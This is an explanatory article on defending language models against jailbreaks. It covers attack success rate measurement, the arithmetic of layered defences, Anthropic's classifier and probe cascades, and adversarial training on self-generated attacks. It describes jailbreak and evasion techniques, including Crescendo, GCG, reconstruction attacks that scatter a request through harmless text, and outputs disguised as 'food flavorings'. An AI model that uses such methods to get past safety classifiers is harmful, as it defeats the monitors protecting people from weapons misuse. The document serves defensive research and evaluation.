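# Detection cascades and self-inoculation against jailbreaks, and why combined defences rarely add up

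## The two kinds of defence, and what it would mean for them to add up

Developers train language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or a way to make a nerve agent. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply anyway. Developers defend against jailbreaks in two main ways. They place detectors around the model to check the prompt, the answer or the model's internal state and block what looks harmful. They also train the model on examples of attacks so that it stops complying with them. Many systems combine several defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The measured benefit of combining defences, compared with using each alone, depends on what one counts and how much protection one expected.

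MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines a jailbreak in much the same way, as user input meant to get around a system's safety constraints. Kumari's *Explained*, a Business Standard article of November 2026, describes prompts that ask the model to play a character with no rules, and prompts that hide the request behind odd spellings, code words or a translation. Crescendo, a technique that Microsoft researchers described in 2024, begins with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden subject over several exchanges, fewer than ten in some of Microsoft's tests. Other jailbreaks are unreadable strings of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, uses an open model's internal gradients to search for a string that makes a compliant answer more likely when the attacker appends it to the request. Strings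 found on one model sometimes work on another.

In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. The user may be innocent, and the planted instruction may look harmless on its own. For example, a request to forward an email is legitimate when it comes from the mailbox's owner but an attack when it comes from a stranger's web page. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), however, follows the security organisation OWASP in treating jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. Separating the two is more useful for judging defences, because a detector that looks for harmful subjects is likely to miss a planted request to forward an email.

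Successful jailbreaks also differ in what they unlock. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a framework for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each jailbreak from zero to three on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

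### Where the defences sit

Luo and Han sort defences by the point at which they act. The first point is training, which includes cleaning the training data as well as safety training. When a prompt comes in, an input guard can screen it. Some input guards only compute a statistic such as perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and tends to be high for GCG's stray tokens. Others are guard models, separate models that classify prompts, or prompts with their answers, as harmful or not. The system can also change the prompt before it reaches the model, for instance by adding a safety instruction.

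Other defences work inside the model while it writes, by steering its choice of the next token or by inspecting its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads these activations. After the model has answered, a second model can revise the answer, and an output guard can read it together with the prompt and block it. Anthropic describes the classifiers it launched with Claude Fable 5 as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Guards are usually separate from the model in this way, so a developer can change one without retraining the other.

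Defences against prompt injection act at many of the same points as defences against jailbreaks. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) lists reformulated queries, training on preferred responses, detectors, and designs that leave fewer openings for an injection.

Detectors can be arranged in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a detection cascade, a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and forwards only suspicious requests to one that uses more. The main attraction is that the, second detector runs on only a small share of requests, such as 5%. In a parallel stack, several detectors all see the traffic and any one of them can block it. This difference matters for the arithmetic below because an attack must get past every detector in a parallel stack, whereas in a cascade it is enough to get past the first.

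Self-inoculation here means training a model on jailbreaks generated by the model itself or by a program attacking it, so that it resists similar attacks later. The term is not established; researchers usually call the method adversarial training on self-generated attacks. The developer keeps the jailbreaks that work, pairs each with the response the model should have given, trains on the pairs, and then repeats the process with the changed model. A self-inoculated model needs no extra component when it is used, but it has been trained only on the attacks this process produced. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, will look for others.

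### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure for both kinds of defence is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains the harmful result, given a stated number of tries and a stated judge. A goal is a single harmful request, such as asking for help with a phishing website. The judge is the person, list of refusal phrases, classifier or other language model used to decide whether a response counts as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is a little misleading, because the rate counts goals, not attacks. If 300 prompts fail on a goal and the next one works, the goal normally counts as a full success for the attacker.

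So the number of tries matters enormously. If each try on a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) work this out for p = 0.01 in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. A single try succeeds 1% of the time, but at least one of 90 tries succeeds about 60% of the time, with no improvement in the attack.

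Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a published comparison of GCG and Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings by which the model picks its words. The comparison reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. But GCG got one response per goal, while Generation Exploitation got the best of 392. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try produces at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the output very random. They reached a success rate of 83% without a jailbreak.

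Extra tries help more against some models than others. Luo and Han used plain requests for 100 goals as a baseline and varied the number of tries per goal. Against Vicuna, an older open model with weak safety training, the success rate rose from 58% with 5 tries per goal to 98% with 80. Against Llama 2, the same increase raised it from 4% to 9%. The benefit depends on how the chance of success per try varies from goal to goal. Repetition helps a lot when many goals have a small but real chance, and hardly at all when the chance is practically zero. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of goals still unbroken after N tries falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α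 means that many goals have a chance close to zero. The ranking of two attacks can therefore change as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random small alterations to the prompt did worse than a more elaborate attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter count, in which a goal is broken only if every try succeeds, so the resulting rate falls as the number of tries rises. This count is useful for measuring how reliable an attack is, but a defender usually cares about the first success. Careful publishers state which count they use. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance of a break within one attempt for chemical and biological misuse. The same company's prompt-injection results range from 2.3% to 94.3% across models "within 15 attacks", as iAfrica's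 *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported in December 2026. The figures for these two kinds of test should not be compared directly.

The choice of judge can change the measured success rate even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models. One attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases gave this attack a 96.0% success rate, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave it 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final responses that a scoring model had selected from Vicuna, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

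This is an extreme case, but ordinary judges disagree as well. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 1,040 responses to GCG attacks on two Llama models. The judges' reported success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark ranked Llama 2 as weaker, with a rate of 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the ranking, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels came from a single annotator and are only a reference point, but the two tools' rankings conflict regardless of those labels. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on testing models by attack and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23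 gave none.

Finally, the attack success rate depends on the set of goals used in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it has done nothing wrong, but the answer raises the attack success rate. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. Testing on such a set makes a defence look worse than it is if it allows the harmless requests, and better if it blocks them.

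That last possibility is why an attack success rate should be reported alongside a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks or the model declines. A detector that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 adversarial prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime, pairs each prompt with a harmless counterpart and reports separate scores for risk and over-refusal. False refusals accumulate when either of two defences can stop a request. If each refuses 1% of harmless requests, together they refuse between 1% and 2%, and the lower figure holds only if they err on the same requests. Overlap between their errors therefore helps with harmless requests but hurts with attacks, because an attack gets through only when both defences miss it.

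### Three yardsticks for a combination

Suppose 100 attacks all succeed against an undefended model. A detector placed in front of the model misses 20 of them. Without the detector, 10 of the attacks succeed against a second version of the model that was trained on attacks. If the developer puts the detector in front of the trained model, how many of the 100 attacks should still succeed?

The crudest estimate of the combined effect is the sum of the separate reductions, which is correct only if the two defences would stop none of the same attacks. Weak defences can meet that condition, but defences whose reductions total more than 100% must overlap. Here the detector removes 80% of the successes and the training removes 90%, a total of 170%, so both would stop some of the same attacks.

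The second yardstick is the independence prediction, which is the joint failure rate expected if the defences fail independently. It is the product of their separate failure rates, here 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2 successful attacks in 100. The trained model fails against a tenth of all attacks, and under independence it also fails against a tenth of the 20 that pass the detector. In one sense the defences then add up, because the detector cuts successful attacks by a factor of 5, the training cuts them by a factor of 10, and the two together cut them by the full factor of 50.

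The pessimistic yardstick assumes complete overlap. If the 20 attacks that the detector misses include all 10 that beat the trained model, those 10 succeed, and the detector adds no protection beyond the training. The table compares this pair with a pair of much weaker defences, for which all three yardsticks give possible values.

| Yardstick | Joint failure rate | Successes in 100 when the defences miss 20 and 10 | Successes in 100 when the defences miss 70 and 80 |
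|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of reductions | p1 + p2 − 1 | −70 (impossible) | 50 |
| Independence prediction | p1·p2 | 2 | 56 |
| Complete overlap | the smaller of p1 and p2 | 10 | 70 |

Real pairs can fall anywhere between the extremes, and a single number fixes where. Write p1 and p2 for the rates at which two defences miss attacks, measured on the same inputs, and r for the correlation of their misses. Then, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out,

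joint failure = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

This identity holds for any two yes-or-no outcomes, regardless of how the defences work. The first term is the independence prediction. The second corrects for shared failure, the tendency of two defences to miss the same attacks. This correction is zero when r is zero, raises the joint failure rate when r is positive and lowers it when r is negative.

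In the example the square root is √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.12. With r = 0.5 the joint failure rate is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, so 8 attacks succeed, four times as many as independence predicts, and the factor of 50 falls to 12.5. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that r cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. For miss rates of 20% and 10%, complete overlap corresponds to r = 0.67, so a correlation of 0.5 is three quarters of the way from independence to complete overlap. For the same reason, values of r are not directly comparable between pairs with different miss rates.

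Combining the defences still helps when the correlation is positive, but the size of the gain depends on which defence was there first. Adding the training to the detector cuts successful attacks from 20 to 8. Adding the detector to the trained model cuts them only from 10 to 8, and someone in that position may well ask whether stopping 2 more attacks justifies the extra false refusals.

"Non-additive" here means a departure from the independence prediction in either direction. If 8 attacks succeed instead of the predicted 2, the combination does worse than predicted. If none succeed, it does better, which would happen if the trained model withstood every attack that slipped past the detector; r would then be about −0.17. This could occur if the detector were good at spotting strings of stray tokens and the model's training dealt mostly with role-play. The combination could do worse than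 predicted if both defences learned from the same collection of known jailbreaks, so that an unfamiliar one defeats both. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that practical guidance recommends stacking defences explicitly because their mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated, and that the security literature contained no measurement of this for any pair of safeguards. Engineers who study redundant machinery established long ago that the reliability of the whole depends on how often the parts fail together.

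The way a study counts successes can also make independent misses look dependent. Suppose the misses in the example are independent, and an attacker gets 15 tries at each goal, each with the same chances. The detector alone would fail on 96% of the goals, the trained model alone on 79%, and the two together on 26%. Multiplying the first two figures gives 77%, which wrongly suggests that the combination did far better than independence predicts. The product is too high because it includes goals where each defence failed on a different try, whereas beating the combination takes a single prompt that gets past both.

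Errors by the judge have the opposite effect. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected attack success rate measured by an imperfect judge as the share of real successes it recognises times the true success rate, plus the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes times the true failure rate. If a judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 3% of failures, whichever defence is in place, the measured rates are 20.4% for the detector, 11.7% for the trained model and 4.7% for the pair. The product of the first two is 2.4%, so a pair of independent defences appears to fail about twice as often as independence predicts. As defences improve, the judge's false positives make up a larger share of the measured rate.

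The identity also holds only when both defences receive the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate that case from two others, in which an attacker writes a new prompt against each defence or attacks the combined system. A defence that rewrites the prompt changes the input to the next one, and an adaptive attacker can search for a single prompt that gets past every defence. Miss rates measured on a fixed list of old attacks do not show how often that search succeeds.

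## Anthropic's classifier cascade

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has tested its detectors both on fixed collections of jailbreaks and against people paid to find new ones. Its first design, from early 2025, used one guard model to check the prompt and another to check the answer. By January 2026 it had built a cascade in which a probe screens all traffic and a guard model examines whatever the probe flags. The cascade costs a small fraction as much to run as the first design, and in Anthropic's tests it was at least as hard to break.

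Both designs are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They mainly guard against universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most of the harmful requests in a field. A novice who wants to make a nerve agent needs reliable answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them is of little use.

### Guards trained from a list of rules

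*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guard models trained using a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is acceptable. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for every category in the constitution. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The guard models are then trained on the resulting examples and a pool of harmless text. When a new danger comes up, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

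The output guard scores the answer after every token, because users expect to see text as the model writes it. Each score estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as a score passes a threshold, but it cannot take back what the user has already read.

For the first test, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for any product.

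Sharma and colleagues then took a sample of the participants' prompts and added the defences one at a time. The attack success rate was about 16% against a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with the input guard as well, and 0.5% with both guards. Safety training made little difference here largely because the participants wrote their prompts to get past the guards, often by rewording a question until it sounded harmless, and a model has little reason to refuse such a question. The sequence doesn't include the output guard on its own, so we can't calculate the rate we would expect if the defences were independent and compare it with the 0.5%.

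Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller guards and new thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, this version lowered the attack success rate on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Compute use rose by 23.7%, and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

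The classifiers did worse in a public test in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with the system and tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants had help that a real attacker would lack, because an automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, an attack success rate of 4.4% on a fixed list had not ruled out a strategy that worked on every question.

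### Judging the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this pair of guards. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request through harmless text, such as a long computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker tells the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The input guard receives an odd but harmless instruction, and the output guard receives advice about flavourings. One prompt can make both guards fail because neither has all the evidence.

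Such tricks also make the model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one trick and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between those two results because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Anthropic's remedy is an exchange classifier, a single guard model that reads the answer together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. Anthropic did not need to train it specially, because the existing input guard already worked well when given both.

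To compare the two designs, Anthropic set the thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs, and paid people to attack them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half as many per query.

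This is weak evidence by itself. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and chance would give two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little. But attackers also needed more time to beat the exchange classifier. Four jailbreaks got every question answered against the old pair, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

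The drawback was a computing cost 50% higher than before.

### What escalation does to catches, false alarms and cost

A cascade saves compute but misses more attacks. Suppose the first detector uses little compute and catches 95% of attacks, the second uses more and catches 90%, and their errors are independent. A cascade that blocks a request only when both flag it catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of attacks, fewer than either detector alone. A system that runs both in parallel and blocks a request when either flags it misses only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of attacks, so it catches 99.5%.

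False alarms follow the same rule. The table is also based on the assumption that the detector using less compute flags 5% of harmless requests and the one using more flags 1%, again independently.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked | Traffic the costly detector reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap detector alone | 95% | 5% | none |
| Costly detector alone | 90% | 1% | all |
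| Cascade, both must flag | 85.5% | 0.05% | about 5% |
| Parallel stack, either can block | 99.5% | 5.95% | all |

In the cascade, the expensive detector reads only about 5% of traffic because almost all traffic is harmless. If the cheap detector costs c1 per request and escalates a share e of requests to a detector that costs c2, the average cost per request is c1 + e·c2. Running both detectors in parallel on every request costs c1 + c2.

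The more the detectors' misses overlap, the more attacks the cascade catches and the fewer the parallel stack catches. With a correlation of 0.5 between misses, the cascade catches 88.8% of attacks and the stack 96.2%. The cascade improves because the more compute-intensive detector overrules the lighter one on fewer real attacks. Whether a developer should want detectors that miss different attacks depends on how their verdicts are combined.

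The table understates how well the cascade can perform, because it holds the thresholds fixed. The cascade blocks only one harmless request in 2,000, which leaves room to lower them. Suppose lower thresholds raise the catch rates to 99% and 97%, and the false alarm rates to 15% and 5%. The cascade now catches 96% of attacks and blocks 0.75% of harmless requests, both better than the costly detector at its original setting. But the costly detector still can't catch an attack that the cheap one lets through, whatever its threshold.

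Anthropic's first cascade used two exchange classifiers. Anthropic set the smaller one to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal collection, which meant sending about 10% of all traffic on to the larger one. The cascade reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, though the updated larger classifier alone accounts for a factor of 3. The attack results hardly changed, with 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. No jailbreak from the bounty programme got answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

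### A probe as the first stage

In that cascade, the smaller first-stage classifier used about 77% of the computing, because it needed a third as much per exchange as the larger one but ran on ten times as many exchanges. Further savings therefore had to come mainly from the first stage. A probe is an obvious candidate because it reuses activations that the protected model computes anyway. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

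The probe itself is simple. At each token t it takes the activations from all layers, strung together into one long vector ψ_t, and computes a score

z_t = a·ψ_t + b

with weights a and a constant b learned in training. A high score means that the exchange looks harmful so far. The difficulty lies in the training labels, which cover only whole exchanges. Imagine two exchanges that open with the same harmless chemistry lesson, after which one turns to a weapon and the other does not. Ordinary training would push the probe towards an estimate of 50% throughout the shared opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

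Anthropic made two changes to deal with this. During training it averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot condemn a whole exchange. (In use, a running average that needs only one stored number replaces the 16-token window.) It also weights the training error at each position by

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

where z̄_t is the smoothed score at token t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is a constant that Anthropic set to 1. A position with a smoothed score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, training concentrates on the passage where the probe detects harm and leaves the innocent opening alone. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight. This suits a detector that runs while the model writes, because a single flag can cut off the rest of the answer.

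Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers who had not contributed to the training data. They compared it with the two classifiers from the first cascade, called external because they run separately from the protected model. They allowed every detector the same rate of false alarms, 0.1% refusals on WildChat. With the probe, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than with the smaller external classifier and almost as low as with the larger one. The probe did worse without the smoothing, without the weighting, or with fewer layers.

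The equal allowance for false alarms holds only for WildChat's general conversation. The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests, and scientists are the users most likely to be affected by a chemical weapons detector's mistakes. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point, even after the harmful part had appeared, so the reported attack success rate may be too low. The attacks were also recorded in advance, so the attackers had no chance to adapt them to the probe.

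How well such a probe works on another model depends partly on that model's size. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) rebuilt the design on 20 open models. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. When the probe was trained to tell true statements from false ones with a million labels, its error fell from 0.18 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion, or by about 14% with each doubling of model size. Error also fell steadily with size on five other tasks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, though at different rates. Probes on larger models also needed far fewer labels. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a probe with a high AUROC may still catch few positives when the false-alarm rate is limited to 0.1%.

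### Averaging the probe with a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues next combined detectors in pairs by averaging their scores:

z = α·z1 + (1 − α)·z2

where α sets the weight of each. This differs from both rules in the table. Take equal weights and a system that blocks when z is above zero. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −2, the average is 0.5 and the system blocks, although the classifier alone would not. If the probe's score is only 1, the average is −0.5 and the request passes. The detector with the more extreme score prevails, whichever it is.

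Combining the probe with the larger external classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly. To explain the difference, the researchers compared how the detectors ranked the attacks by suspiciousness. The rankings from the probe and the larger classifier agreed less than those from the two external classifiers. The researchers concluded that the errors of the probe and an external classifier are more independent than those of two external classifiers.

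This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A rank correlation covers all the attacks, including the great majority that both detectors catch easily. The correlation r in the formula for joint failure measures only whether the two detectors miss the same attacks. With an attack success rate of 1.4%, that depends on at most about a hundred of the 7,000 exchanges. Two detectors could rank the other exchanges quite differently and still miss the same hundred.

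The gain from averaging is more direct evidence, but the probe was already stronger than the smaller classifier, so it could be expected to help more. The researchers also chose α for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

If the errors are more independent, it is probably because the probe reads the protected model's activations while the external classifiers read text. Differences in training probably don't explain it, since all three detectors learned from the same kind of synthetic data and the probe's training labels even came from another Constitutional Classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the final output, but recorded attacks cannot test that claim.

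Averaging can also reduce computation. In another experiment, the system used only the probe's score when it was below a threshold, and otherwise averaged it with the larger classifier's score. This let through fewer of the recorded attacks than running the larger classifier on everything, with about a hundredth of the computation.

### The production system

The version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same design. A probe scores every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system can therefore block an exchange that the classifier alone would pass, so the arithmetic for a cascade in which both stages must flag an exchange does not apply exactly. The probe still limits how many attacks the system can catch, because any attack it doesn't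 escalate goes through.

Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In the bounty programme, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table compares these results with those of the earlier systems, as Cunningham and colleagues report them.

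| System | Added computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

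The clearest result is the saving in compute. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade of two classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's 87% drop compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from early 2025, which was a rise of 19 refusals and not statistically significant. The drop is a little under a third when compared with the 0.073% for Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old pair. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one does. Some refusals may also be correct, because some of the flagged queries may be real attempts to obtain weapons information.

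One vulnerability is too few to rank the last three systems by robustness. A system with the old pair's rate would still have one or none in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. A more reliable comparison combines the three systems that judge prompt and answer jointly, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 43% of the old rate. Anthropic also changed the programme before it tested the cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The samples should have helped the attackers, but the lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged reports that would have only just met the threshold.

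### Other ways to route requests

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and lets a language model decide the rest, so the probe can block an obvious attack on its own. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using it on all of them, though the error bars were wide, and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. The test covered only prompts, and only requests for help with cyberattacks.

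This supports the general design, but the same work found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed how the probes combine their token scores. None of their techniques significantly reduced the success of adaptive attackers, which is evidence against the idea that activations are hard to manipulate.

A fixed cascade also sends every request through its detectors in the same order, so a confident error by the lightweight detector is final. SCOUT, a defence against prompt injection that Zhang, Li and colleagues present in *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), instead chooses the detectors for each request. It looks up similar past inputs, and a small language model uses them to predict which of several lightweight detectors will be right. Those detectors run together and vote, and if they disagree too much, the system can call GPT-4o.

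The detectors do have different strengths. In one category of attacks, a small classifier missed none and GPT-4o missed 21%. In another, the small classifier missed 36% and GPT-4o missed 14%. On the whole benchmark of 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs, SCOUT missed 6.3% of attacks, while GPT-4o run on every input missed 11.8%. SCOUT also took 40% less time, but it passed only 92.8% of the harmless inputs, compared with 97.9% for GPT-4o. In total, SCOUT missed 14 fewer attacks and raised 10 more false alarms.

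### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Nearly all the figures for Constitutional Classifiers come from Anthropic, which built the classifiers, ran the bounty programmes, designed the automated grading and measured its own traffic. Many of the attackers were outsiders, which makes the results somewhat more credible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR 2026, an academic conference, but peer reviewers do not repeat the attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Each examined several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

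The most important outside result since then came in February 2026, when UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for developing universal jailbreaks that needs to know only whether the system blocked an input. The institute believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The result cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's counts of vulnerabilities per thousand queries, but it suggests that the hours a human attacker needs are a poor guide to what an automated attack can find.

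In June 2026, a narrower jailbreak led the US government to order the suspension of access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic continued to claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Mythos (Willison, 2026). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks this one known technique "in over 99% of cases".

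A classifier also protects only the traffic it screens. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic deliberately exempts some users as well, after vetting them by hand. It supplements the classifiers with a bug bounty, monitoring of forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, and rapid-response options.

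Since June 2026 Anthropic has also had Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it answers, a method described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It only marks conversations for investigation, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, whereas the same false alarm rate would be a serious problem for a detector that blocks. The 78% measures agreement with another detector, so it does not account for harm that both miss. Self-assessment has, however, revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

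## Models trained on attacks against themselves

Detectors such as Anthropic's don't change the model they protect, so once an attack gets past them, the model's own training is the only remaining defence. Self-inoculation is meant to make the model more resistant by training it on attacks aimed at it. The academic system described below cut the success of recorded jailbreaks by a third to two thirds on models that already had safety training. However, training against a live attacker accounts for only part of that gain, and attackers who spread a request over several turns still succeed against the trained models most of the time.

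### The loop and its weak points

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. In it, an inner optimisation searches for inputs on which the current model does worst, and an outer one adjusts the model to do better on them. Developers of language models run these two steps in a loop.

The loop starts with an attacker, usually a search algorithm or a language model, that tries to get harmful answers out of the current model. This step optimises only for success, so the attacker tends to repeat a trick that works and produce too little variety. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, saw this when they trained an attacker against a model that never changed. The attacker ended up using a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, and it kept writing about disinformation campaigns whatever subject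 they gave it. Search algorithms can be far too slow for a training loop. They test so many candidate prompts that some earlier methods needed hours to produce one attack.

Next, a judge classifies which attacks worked, and the developer keeps those. If the judge mislabels a harmful answer as safe, the loop can't train the model to stop giving it. If a developer uses the same guard model as the judge in training and as the output guard in the finished product, the two defences will also tend to fail together. Training removes harmful answers that the guard recognises, so those that remain are disproportionately ones it can't recognise. The guard will then miss a larger share of them than its separate miss rate suggests, which would increase r in the formula for joint failure.

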